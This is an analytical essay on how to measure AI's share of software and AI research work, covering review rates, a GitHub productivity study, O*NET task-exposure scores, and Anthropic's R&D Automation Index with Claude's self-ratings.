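Code often gets little review elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. In the repositories covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the review rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower than the rate for others, which stayed at about 80%. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that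 a few prolific people caused it and that typical developers got their AI-written code reviewed about as often as their other code.

A count of accepted changes can therefore rise because people are checking less. An alternative is to count the changes that still need a person. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, but that about 88% of code changes still need a human to steer or contribute. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, likewise concludes that AI is automating some components of AI R&D while humans remain involved, and finds no significant acceleration overall.

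AI writes most of the lines of code at Google DeepMind, but it makes about 12% of code changes without human help. Both figures can be true because a single human instruction can be enough to put a thousand-line change among the 88% that involved human help. The stricter measure, based on changes, is far from its ceiling, so it can still register progress. However, it doesn't distinguish between a researcher correcting one detail and a researcher designing the whole change. If agents came to need one correction where they used to need ten, the share of changes involving human help would stay at 88%.

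### From commits to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide the most detailed comparison across stages in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and autonomous agents that take on a task and return a finished pull request. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, provided records of who used Copilot and when. For other tools, the researchers looked for traces in public projects, such as the configuration file that Claude Code reads.

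The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people secretly using AI. They then measured how each developer's weekly output changed from the 11 weeks before adoption. The main results are for weeks 21 to 30, because people experiment a lot when they first get a new tool.

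| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents alongside a developer | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

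The same tools multiply lines by 17 and releases by 1.3. The last column adds up the effects of the three generations, which the study estimated partly on different developers, so it doesn't describe any one group that went from no AI to all three tools. Claude Code users made 29% more releases, while the estimates for Copilot's and Codex's interactive agents were close to zero. Claude Code's early users may have been more skilled, which could explain the difference.

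Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

(*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* is the percentage by which a stage's output initially rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, describes how easily additional material can replace human effort. Values of about 0.75 for *θ* and 0.25 for *σ* fit the autocomplete results best, so *ρ* is −3. With *σ* this low, extra code is of little use without more people to turn it into working software.

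With these values, even an unlimited supply of lines could raise output at the next stage by only 59%. Applying the formula at all five steps from lines to releases limits the increase in releases to about 9%. Autocomplete users made 10% more releases, which is roughly that limit, so according to the model a tool that wrote lines even faster would have added almost nothing. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, and under the model the difference comes from their help at later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

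Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and don't claim to have identified how software production works. The model also holds human effort at each stage fixed, though developers who save time on typing can spend it on reviewing and testing. More of the gain would then reach later stages than the formula predicts.

### Other explanations for the gap

Besides human bottlenecks, the effect could shrink because developers adopt new tools when they are starting a busy period, which would inflate the apparent effect on code. Demirer and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis for two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, was associated with a 23% rise in commits, compared with 109% for interactive agents. Busy periods may therefore account for some of the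 increase in commits, but probably not most of it.

Agents also tend to write longer code than people do, which probably explains part of the very large effect on lines. It cannot explain why the effect then falls from 2.8 times for commits to 1.3 times for releases. Smaller commits do not seem to explain that drop either, since the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

Slow reviews are a more promising explanation. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 companies and found that coding gains only partly led to more software output. For agents, they attribute the shortfall to code reviews, which took longer, involved more comments and more often required revisions. Anthropic likewise reports that human review has become a bottleneck. Review is probably less important in the GitHub study, because many open-source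 changes don't get an outside review. The effect in that study also shrinks from 17.3 times for lines to 2.5 times for pull requests before a reviewer would normally see the work.

Another possibility is that the additional releases hadn't appeared yet. The effect on releases built up gradually, so the estimate for weeks 21 to 30 may be somewhat too low. But the median Claude Code user in this part of the analysis made about one release every two weeks before adoption, so most of the additional work should have had time to reach a release within half a year, unless it belonged to new projects that weren't ready.

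The release figures also come from a smaller group, because the method requires at least one release in the weeks before adoption. Only 2,800 of more than 17,000 Claude Code users qualified. AI increased commits less for active developers, so if this group was unusually active, part of the gap could come from comparing different people. However, interactive agents raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter of developers, three times their overall effect on releases. Demirer and colleagues also found the same shrinking pattern across levels of activity.

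A more basic problem is that releases vary in size. A team that publishes a new version every two weeks can put twice as much into each one without releasing more often. Release counts can therefore understate the gain from AI, while line counts can overstate it. Narrowing the gap between the two measures would require measuring how much each release improved the software, but the study had no direct measure of quality.

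### From releases to use

If the new software were valuable, people would presumably use it, so Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores. The number of new products there has grown. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new Google Play apps had been falling for years but recovered from about 42,000 a month in January 2025 to 60,000.

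Total use did not rise to match. The researchers added up the downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months, using ratings instead for iPhone apps because Apple doesn't publish downloads. The totals were roughly flat for iPhone and Android apps, while those for Chrome extensions kept falling, as they had before agents arrived. A larger share of new products also failed to find an audience. During 2025, the share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

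One explanation is that AI makes it worthwhile to publish apps that few people want. Another is that the new apps are just as good, but users have limited attention and app stores can promote only so many products. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which is right. They also note that they have barely a year of data since agents became available, and that people need time to discover apps and developers need time to improve them.

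These results don't carry over directly to AI companies, because the study leaves out software for internal use. Competition for users' attention matters much less there, since a researcher is usually waiting for the code for an experiment. Low-value work could still be a problem, as agents make it easy to run experiments that previously wouldn't have seemed worth the effort. Anthropic describes an "explosion" of new ideas, tools and simulations among its staff, far more than it can pursue.

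## Shares of tasks in studies of job exposure

A list of tasks can include work that a count of code leaves out, such as choosing a question or interpreting a result. Labour economists have used task lists for more than twenty years to study which jobs a new technology affects. Several of the best-known figures about AI and work are shares of the tasks on such a list. These shares vary with who rates the tasks, how strict the test for exposure is, and how finely the list divides the job.

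### Occupations as lists of tasks

The task approach treats an occupation as a set of tasks that technology can affect in different ways. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane classified tasks as routine or non-routine, and as cognitive or manual, to explain why computers replaced people in some tasks and helped them in others. Ratings of whole occupations miss these differences. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) cites Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, who found that estimates of high automation risk fell to 9–14% across OECD countries once they accounted for the mix of tasks within each occupation.

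Most studies take their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database. Researchers give each task a rating *r* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*, with the weights in each occupation adding up to 1. The occupation's exposure is then

*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ.

If the weights are equal and every rating is either 0 or 1, an occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that pass the test. To turn this into a share of workers, researchers add up the employment of all occupations above some level of exposure, often 50%. A slight change in ratings can then add millions of people to the count by lifting a large occupation from 49% to 51%.

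### The rubric of *GPTs are GPTs*

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, applied this method to large language models, and most later work builds on their rubric. They used a version of O\*NET with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. A task counts as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would let a worker finish it in at most half the time at equal quality. Equal quality means whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% cutoff somewhat arbitrary.

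Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill using the best OpenAI model of early 2023, which could take in about 2,000 words at a time. They put each task in one of three classes. A fourth class, for tasks that need image capabilities, was merged into E2 for the analysis. Three measures, α, β and ζ, weight the classes differently.

| Class | Test | Example from the rubric | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
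| E0 | AI does not halve the time | Repairing faulty products | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E1 | The model alone halves the time | Applying theoretical expertise to create new technology | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2 | The model would halve the time with additional software | Negotiating contracts | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two in E1, five in E2 and three in E0, would score 20% on α, 45% on β and 70% on ζ. By the human ratings, the share of US workers in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed was 3% on α, 19% on β and 49% on ζ. The most quoted result, that about 80% of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, uses β.

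Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks. They agreed on α about 81% of the time, but each put only about 15% of tasks in E1, and two raters who assigned E1 at that rate at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their α ratings was only 0.22. The correlation was higher on the measures that include E2, at 0.59 for β and 0.65 for ζ, although people and GPT-4 gave the same β rating only about 66% of the time.

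The E1 example in the table comes from the O\*NET list for computer research scientists, the occupation closest to AI R&D. The rubric's justification for the label is that the model learned theory in training and that the user can describe the relevant principles in text. Neither point shows that a chatbot from 2023 would have halved the time needed to invent something that works. The entry gets a single label even though it covers both looking up a known method, where the model might have saved far more than half the time, and finding a new one, where it might have saved almost none.

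### Different raters, different shares

Ratings from 2023 are out of date, but newer ratings have not produced a stable figure. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Yin and colleagues to apply the original rubric with three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), two Claude models used the same rubric to rate how far people could delegate 18,796 tasks to agents, and the headline figure was 51.4% with one and 35.3% with the other. Each model mostly repeated its own ratings when asked again, so the gap reflects one model's consistently higher ratings. A forecaster who changed rating models between two surveys could mistake this difference for a year of AI progress.

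The weight for E2 matters even more. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven openly available models rate O\*NET tasks against a rubric for current agents. They then varied how much credit a task gets if AI would need additional software or image capabilities to halve the time it takes. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations with exposure above a half.

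| Credit for E2 tasks | GPT-4's ratings from 2023 | New ratings from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 |

Exposure has risen since 2023 if E2 tasks get no credit and fallen if they get full credit. The newer models more often rated tasks as ones AI could speed up directly, but their ratings much less often assumed that someone would build the missing software. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can determine the right weight for E2 tasks, because the choice depends on how much unrealised potential one wants to count.

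Different measures of exposure often disagree about which occupations are most exposed. Lund and colleagues cite work by Frank and colleagues, who found that scores from a decade of studies were only weakly correlated, and some were negatively correlated. Some newer measures rank occupations much as β does. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 between its measure and β across all occupations, but the correlation drops to between 0.38 and 0.43 when physical tasks are left out. The two measures therefore mostly agree that AI affects desk work more than manual work. They agree much less about exposure within desk work, which makes up nearly all of AI research.

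### What people use AI for

The Anthropic Economic Index measures what people do with AI, rather than what AI could do, by matching samples of conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. In data from January 2025, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations. Anthropic put the figure at 49% a year later, after pooling the data from all its reports. Because a task stays in the pooled data once it has appeared, this measure can rise but not fall.

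*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully, because whether a task appears in the data shows little about how much of a job AI can do. It weighted each task by its length, its frequency and Claude's success rate, which Claude judged from the transcripts. Data entry workers were among the most affected, although only two of their nine tasks appeared in the data, because one of the two was entering data from documents, which takes up most of their time and which Claude usually does successfully. The share for microbiologists was lower than a count of tasks would suggest, because Claude covered half of their tasks but not their laboratory work.

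Success rates also change estimates of productivity. Anthropic had calculated that widespread use of AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. The calculation weights the logarithm of each task's speedup by the task's share of wages and adds up the results. To allow for failures, Appel and colleagues multiplied each logarithm by the success rate. For example, college-level requests on Claude.ai had a speedup of 12 and a success rate of 66%, so they counted as having a speedup of about 5. The adjustment lowered the estimate to 1.2 points for use on Claude.ai and 1.0 for use through the API, which mostly serves businesses. These estimates may still be too high, because the adjustment assumes that a failed attempt wastes no time. On the other hand, the data are from November 2025, and Claude has improved a great deal since then.

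The cutoff for counting a task is less visible than the success rates but affects the result more. The 1.8 points include only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. Including every task with at least 15 conversations would raise the estimate to about 5 points, only because more tasks would count.

In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic combined theoretical ratings with data on actual use in a measure called observed exposure. A task counts if the 2023 ratings put it in E1 or E2 and enough people use Claude for it at work. Tasks that people hand over entirely get full weight, while those they work on with Claude get half. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the tasks, weighting each by the time it takes. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical share was 94% but the observed share was only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed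 exposure of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of workers had none.

Slow adoption may explain part of the gap between 94% and 33%, but the gap also includes use that Anthropic cannot see, such as work done with other companies' models. The filter also excludes anything that raters considered impossible in 2023. If agents learned to do an E0 task and every company adopted them, observed exposure would not change. A forecaster who extrapolated observed exposure would therefore be projecting a measure capped by the 2023 ratings.

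### Splitting and merging the same tasks

The people who compiled O\*NET had to decide where one task ends and the next begins, and nothing about AI determines where those boundaries should be. In the invented project from the first section, AI did 15 of 24 tasks, or 62.5%, including 10 of the 12 coding tasks. If the same coding work had been divided into 48 tasks, of which AI did 40, its share of all tasks would have been 75%. If the coding had been listed as a single task that AI did not finish alone, its share would have been about 38%.

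| How the list divides coding | Tasks done by AI | Share of tasks | Share by original hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks | 15 of 24 | 62.5% | 52% |
| 48 tasks | 45 of 60 | 75% | 52% |
| 1 task | 5 of 13 | 38% | 19% |

The agents wrote the same code in every row. Splitting raises the share by giving more weight to coding, which AI does best. Weighting by hours prevents this, but it doesn't help with merging. A single coding task can get only one rating, so the ten pieces that AI completed don't count because it left two unfinished.

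Finer lists can also count work that AI has only partly done. If each of the two unfinished coding tasks had four pieces, and AI did three of the four, the list of 48 would show 46 done by AI. The share would rise to 85% by count and 57% by hours. Requiring AI to finish tasks unaided therefore tends to give lower shares on coarse lists, because one remaining human step keeps the whole task from counting.

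Under the halving test, merging tasks can raise or lower measured exposure. If AI can eliminate six hours of a ten-hour task but can't help with the other four, the whole task passes and all ten hours count as exposed. Splitting the task into those two parts would reduce the exposed time to six hours. If AI could eliminate only four of the ten hours, none of the hours would count when the task is measured whole, but four would count if it were split.

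Researchers have tried to limit how much the way a task is split affects its exposure rating. Mouchel and colleagues told their models to break each task into two to five parts and to rate the task by the part that takes most of the time, so that a task consisting mainly of a long examination does not count as exposed because it also includes a quick draft. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) splits each task once, into three to seven parts with fixed shares of its time, and asks what percentage of each part's time AI could save. Asking for a percentage avoids a cutoff for what counts as exposed, and fixing the parts means all raters judge the same ones. The overall level of exposure may still depend on how the first split was made.

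### From exposed tasks to an automated job

People often move from a high share of exposed tasks to the conclusion that AI will soon do most of a job. Written out in full, the argument needs several more premises:

1. AI could greatly speed up most of the tasks on the job's list.
2. AI will take over the tasks that it could speed up.
3. The tasks are separable, so AI can do some of them without affecting the others.
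4. The list covers all of the work, including coordination.
5. People do not acquire new tasks as AI takes over the old ones.
6. Therefore, AI will do most of the job.

Exposure studies provide evidence only for the first premise. A task that takes half as long with AI counts as exposed, but a person may still have to work for the remaining time. Even if every task in an occupation were exposed, the job could need half of its original hours.

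Tasks are not separable, because how much checking AI's work needs depends on which steps come before and after it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A data scientist, for example, defines a question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps, the data scientist can check just the draft report. If the AI steps are scattered among human ones, each AI step needs its own check.

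Checking a chain of AI steps once at the end can take less than half as long as checking each step, even though the share of exposed steps is the same. Suppose that AI succeeds at each of three steps 90% of the time, that a check takes an hour and always catches failures, and that AI starts again after a failure. Checking each step separately takes 3.3 hours on average. Checking only at the end takes 1.4 hours on average, although the whole chain succeeds only 73% of the time. Giving AI a step that a person would do better can even be worthwhile, because handing that step to a person would break the chain.

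O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so Demirer and colleagues took sequences from a catalogue of business processes and had a language model put O\*NET tasks in order. In both sets, the steps people give to AI appeared in unbroken runs more often than they would by chance. Among workflows with equal shares of exposed steps, people used AI less in those where the exposed steps were more scattered.

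It is harder to test whether a task list is complete, because nobody can count what it omits. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that lists may leave out skills that a job tacitly requires, and that their analysis would largely fail if tasks were a poor description of work. Lund and colleagues say that lists probably also omit judgment, trust and relationships. They also note that O\*NET has no separate category for the data workers who prepare material for training AI, so part of AI development is missing. An occupation's list may also not match any particular worker's job. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) found in job advertisements that exposure differs between junior and senior positions in the same occupation, which a single list per occupation cannot show.

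The task lists include some coordination, such as meetings and negotiations. Raters found these tasks hard to judge because AI would help only if several people changed their habits. The effort of passing work from one person to another is easier to miss because it happens between tasks. If coordination took a quarter of a researcher's week but wasn't on the list, and AI did none of it, a measured share of 60% would be only 45% of the actual work.

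Task lists also change while AI is being adopted. Lund and colleagues counted twelve updates to O\*NET since 2023, which added, dropped and re-rated tasks. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo have long argued that automation's effect on workers depends on how quickly new tasks replace old ones. In the invented project, the researcher spent 5.7 of 44 hours supervising agents, a task nobody would have listed before there were agents. New tasks can lower AI's share even as it does more. If AI does 60 of 100 tasks and people then take on 20 new ones, its share drops from 60% to 50%. A forecast based on the old list would omit those 20 tasks, though AI would have to learn them too before it could do the whole job.

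When these premises fail, the share usually overstates how close a job is to full automation. It can also understate it, since a list could omit routine work that AI does easily, and a chain of automated steps can include some that raters thought unsuitable for AI. Task lists made for AI research can reduce some of these errors, though any list requires a decision about how to divide the work into tasks.

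### Potential and prediction

Defenders of exposure scores can reply that they never made this argument. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that they made no predictions about when people would develop or adopt the technology, and that exposure does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. Mouchel and colleagues describe exposure as a signal of where AI could plausibly be useful. On this view, readers are at fault if they treat a measure of potential as a forecast.

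Later evidence supports part of this defence. Across four reports of the Anthropic Economic Index, 97% of the tasks people used Claude for were ones the 2023 ratings had classed as E1 or E2. The ratings were therefore quite good at identifying where people would use AI, but much less useful for predicting what would happen to jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers between late 2022 and early 2026. They did find a 14% drop in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations, but it was barely statistically significant.

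Potential is also harder to separate from prediction than the reply implies. Raters put a task in E2 if they judged that software that did not yet exist would halve the time it took, and β gives this judgment half the weight of a demonstrated ability. Market research analysts and general paediatricians had almost the same score in 2023, 0.50 and 0.48. In the version of their index that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match actual use of Claude, the analysts scored 0.89 and the paediatricians 0.05.

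## Task lists for AI research and the levels of automation on them

O\*NET's 15 tasks for computer research scientists are too broad to track the automation of AI research, because a single rating would combine work that AI already does with work that people still do themselves. Epoch AI's list, published in June 2026, covers only frontier AI companies and divides their work much more finely. Anthropic has since used Epoch AI's rating scale to build an index of automation in its own research. According to the index, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, but the same ratings would also support a headline figure of 0% or of over 90%.

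### Epoch AI's list

Epoch AI compiled its list from earlier research and brainstorming. Its six categories follow the research cycle, and each has its own inputs and outputs. Work in the "Run" category, for example, might start with a benchmark and the software needed to use it, and end with a set of results. The category has three parts, each divided into individual tasks: monitoring training runs and fixing problems with them, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping models available to customers. Epoch AI considered organising the list by stages of model development instead, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would then have appeared several times.

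Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, counts 62 tasks on the list. AI already leads in writing code, reviewing code, generating training data and launching runs. The least automated tasks are choosing what to work on, deciding what to release and allocating computing power. AI may help people think about these, but people make the decisions. Epoch AI rated no task as fully autonomous.

The three people who wrote the list made these ratings and call them quite subjective. The ratings describe how companies usually do the work, which may involve much less automation than AI makes possible. A rating could therefore rise because more companies started using AI for that task, even if the models had not improved.

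Epoch AI went into more detail on tasks that require "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a promising training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be good at them. If AI does poorly on these tasks, the extra entries lower the share of listed tasks that it does well in a simple count.

### The six levels

The scale runs from AL0 to AL5. The examples in the table are invented and all concern the same task of diagnosing and fixing a training run that has become unstable.

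| Level | What AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing useful | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault alone |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups or brainstorming, with no change in how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task while a person drives | AI writes a script to plot the logs, and the engineer does the rest |
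| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task under close direction | The engineer lists four possible causes, agents test them, and the engineer interprets the results and chooses a fix |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task from a general request, with a person supervising | The engineer asks for a stable run, corrects the agent once and approves its fix |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the problem, fixes it and restarts the run |

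A task can reach AL4, where AI leads it, while a person still makes every consequential decision, such as which direction research should take. Epoch AI's list rates choosing the direction of research as a separate task, so AI could lead all the coding at a company without having any say in what the code is for. The word "leads" is easy to misread as covering both. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the risk of a shift to AI leading as one of AI making more consequential decisions, including the choice of research direction.

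The levels mainly describe how work is divided between AI and the person directing it, not how much time AI saves. An engineer who closely directs agents and finishes a month's work in two days is at AL3, while one who hands over a ten-minute chore and approves the result is at AL4. An average level would mean little, because the definitions don't establish that the step from AL2 to AL3 is the same size as the step from AL4 to AL5.

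### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. The company wanted to show the public how much of the work of developing AI was being done by AI. Epoch AI had rated typical practice across the industry from outside, while Anthropic could draw on records of its own staff's work.

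According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic extracted about 15,000 model development tasks from a sample of its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It then grouped them into a tree with 542 nodes. Of these, 378 are the finest categories, with an average of about 40 sampled tasks each, and 164 are broader headings.

These categories form a fixed basket, a list kept the same so that later measurements cover the same work. For each category, Claude investigated how people did the work and what part AI played in it. A separate Claude model then assigned a level from AL0 to AL5. Anthropic compared a set of Claude's ratings with those of its staff.

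In August 2025, the starting point of the index, most of the work was at "assists". By February 2026, Claude still led less than 1% of it. The share then rose quickly:

| Month in 2026 | Work that Claude led | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| March | 1% | |
| April | 3% | +2 |
| May | 12% | +9 |
| June | 14% | +2 |
| July | 22% | +8 |
| August | 26% | +4 |

May and July account for 17 of the 25 points gained after March. Assigning levels to whole categories should produce uneven steps, because all the work in a category changes level at once. A small improvement could move a large category from "collaborates" to "leads", but the figure would not change if a category improved a lot and stayed at "collaborates". Judging the speed of automation from one or two months of the index could therefore be badly misleading.

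### 0%, 26% or over 90%

The headline depends on the level at which work starts to count as automated.

| What counts as automated | Share in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AL5 only: AI works autonomously | 0% |
| AL4 and above: AI at least leads | 26% |
| AL3 and above: AI at least collaborates | over 90% |

Depending on which level counts as automation, someone could truthfully report that AI had automated none of Anthropic's research, about a quarter of it or nearly all of it. The share at each level also changes at different times. The share at AL3 and above has little room left to grow, the share at AL4 and above is rising steeply, and the share at AL5 hasn't changed. A forecaster who had followed only the "leads" figure would have seen almost nothing in February, even if much of the work had already moved from "assists" to "collaborates".

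The zero is about what one would expect from steady progress, so it need not mean that the last step is especially hard. Suppose that the categories differ in how far AI has automated them, that these differences follow a bell curve, and that the levels are evenly spaced. If 90% of the work has reached AL3 and 26% has reached AL4, only about 0.5% should have reached AL5, which would be two of the 378 categories, few enough to miss.

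The last step could still be harder than the others. A company may also require a person to approve each result, for safety or legal reasons, long after the approvals stop affecting the results. The share at AL5 would then stay at zero whatever the models could do. At present, the zero seems to reflect a limit on ability as well. In Globaia's account of METR's investigation at Anthropic, AI still needed people's help to achieve anything major in core model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

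For most purposes, "leads" is probably the most useful of the three lines, because it is far from both 0% and 100%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that forecasters have begun to extrapolate from the index. However, even if the index reached 100% at AL4, a person would still make requests and approve results for every kind of task. The index doesn't measure how much human time that would take, which would matter a great deal.

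### How much each category counts

A share of "the work" also depends on how much weight each of the 378 categories gets. If all categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 categories. If each counted in proportion to its number of tasks in the sample, 26% would be about 3,900 tasks, and those might come from a few dozen common categories or from hundreds of rare ones. Globaia, which redrew Anthropic's chart, doesn't give the weights.

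An invented example shows how much this can matter. A company's sample contains 200 repairs of failing tests, which would each take a person half an hour, and two decisions about the design of the next model, which would each take 60 hours. AI leads all the repairs and none of the decisions.

| Weight | Calculation | Share that AI leads |
|---|---|---|
| Each task counts equally | 200 of 202 | 99% |
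| Each category counts equally | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Human hours without AI | 100 of 220 | 45% |

Weighting by hours is usually the best of these for estimating how much labour AI could replace, but hours don't reflect a task's importance. A bad design decision could waste months of computing power, while a badly repaired test might waste an afternoon.

Weights based on the number of tasks in written records also tend to overstate AI's share, even when Claude rates every task correctly. Work done with agents leaves logs, requests and summaries, so it is easy to find and to break into many tasks, while three researchers who settle the direction of a project over lunch may leave one line on Slack.

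### Claude's ratings of Claude

Claude's ratings matched those of staff exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task gave the same level only 35% of the time. Claude could agree with staff more often than they agree with each other, without knowing more than they do, by giving the most common answer. Suppose that, of every five staff members, three would rate a task AL3, one AL2 and one AL4. Two independent staff ratings would match 44% of the time, while a model that always chose AL3 would match a staff rating 60% of the time.

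The comparison suggests that Claude is more consistent than a single employee, which is useful for a monthly index. If a different employee rated each category every month, much of the index's movement would be noise. But Claude could make the same errors every month, and staff may share some of them, for example if they too overlook work that leaves few records.

Staff agreed only 35% of the time, which implies that their ratings were more spread out than the August index. In August, over 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above and 26% was above it, so at least 64% was exactly at that level. Two people assigning levels at random in those proportions would agree about 48% of the time. The comparison may have included earlier months, when more of the work was at lower levels. Alternatively, staff may see larger differences between tasks than Claude does, in which case the index would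 put too much work in the middle.

Claude and staff agreed within one level in 97% of cases, but they differed by exactly one level in 38%, which matters because the headline figure of 26% of the work at AL4 depends on the line between two neighbouring levels. In the most extreme case, if the 38% rate applied across the index, staff might put none of the work at AL4 if Claude always rated higher, or as much as 64% if Claude always rated lower. The true share is probably much closer to 26%, since errors in both directions partly cancel out. Narrowing the range would require knowing how often Claude rated higher than staff and how often lower, especially between AL3 and AL4.

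Even if Claude misrated AL3 and AL4 work at the same rate, the errors would not cancel completely, because there is much more work at AL3 than at AL4. Suppose that 70% of the work is really at AL3 and 20% at AL4, and that Claude mistakes one level for the other 10% of the time. It would rate 7% of the work too high and 2% too low, so the index would show 25% instead of 20%. Such errors probably don't explain the rise since March, though. If half the work had been at AL3 in March and Claude had mistakenly rated a tenth of it as AL4, the index would have shown at least 5% that month, not 1%.

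A model that grades the work of similar models could make systematic errors, not just random ones. Claude may give too much credit to work that resembles what it would have written, and the model that investigates a task and the model that assigns the level may miss the same things. Agents also write many of the records used as evidence. If an agent writes in its summary that it diagnosed a fault, the rating model may not find out that an engineer had already pointed to the cause in conversation.

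Changing the rating model could also distort the index. In *The Delegation Divide*, switching from one Claude model to another moved the headline figure by 16 points. A similar shift here would be larger than the rise in Anthropic's index from May to August. Whenever Anthropic replaces the rating model, it could have the old and new models rate the same month, so that readers can see how much of a change comes from the new model.

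Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams and have them monitor figures such as these. They would help the index most by rating a random sample of tasks themselves, after talking to the people involved and before seeing Claude's ratings. Another company's model could check the ratings with less effort, but it would rely on the same records as Claude.

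### When the work changes and the list does not

If Anthropic drew up a new task list every month, AI's share could rise just because staff had started doing more of the work that AI is good at. A fixed list avoids this, much as price statisticians use a fixed basket of goods so that a change in what people buy doesn't look like a change in prices. But a fixed list gradually stops describing what people do, and AI is changing work at Anthropic quickly.

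Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention has become the bottleneck, and employees increasingly do "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to see what the agents are doing. The July basket can include only the kinds of meta-work that existed in July, and it cannot reflect later growth in the time they take. If people lead most of this new work, the index will overstate AI's share of what the company does.

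The index can also understate AI's share, if agents lead more and more work that is missing from the basket. This could happen because AI makes it worthwhile to do things that nobody would have done before, such as the 800 fixes that Claude made in April. Epoch AI raises a more extreme possibility, that future AI systems will improve AI by routes that don't resemble human research at all. A list based on how people work now would then miss most of the work that mattered.

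The index can show whether AI has taken over the kinds of work that people did in July 2026, which helps in judging whether those people could be replaced. It is a poor measure of the share of today's work that AI does, and it will get worse as the basket ages. A comment on the Redwood Research blog overstates the problem when it argues that the "fraction of work done by AIs" is a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

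Anthropic drew up the basket in July 2026, but the index goes back to August 2025, so the earlier ratings cover the kinds of work done in July 2026 and leave out tasks that had disappeared by then. For example, if staff used to compile a weekly report by hand and stopped once agents could answer the same questions directly, the report would be missing from the index in every month. If people had done most of the work that disappeared, the index would overstate AI's share in 2025 and so understate how much that share has changed since.

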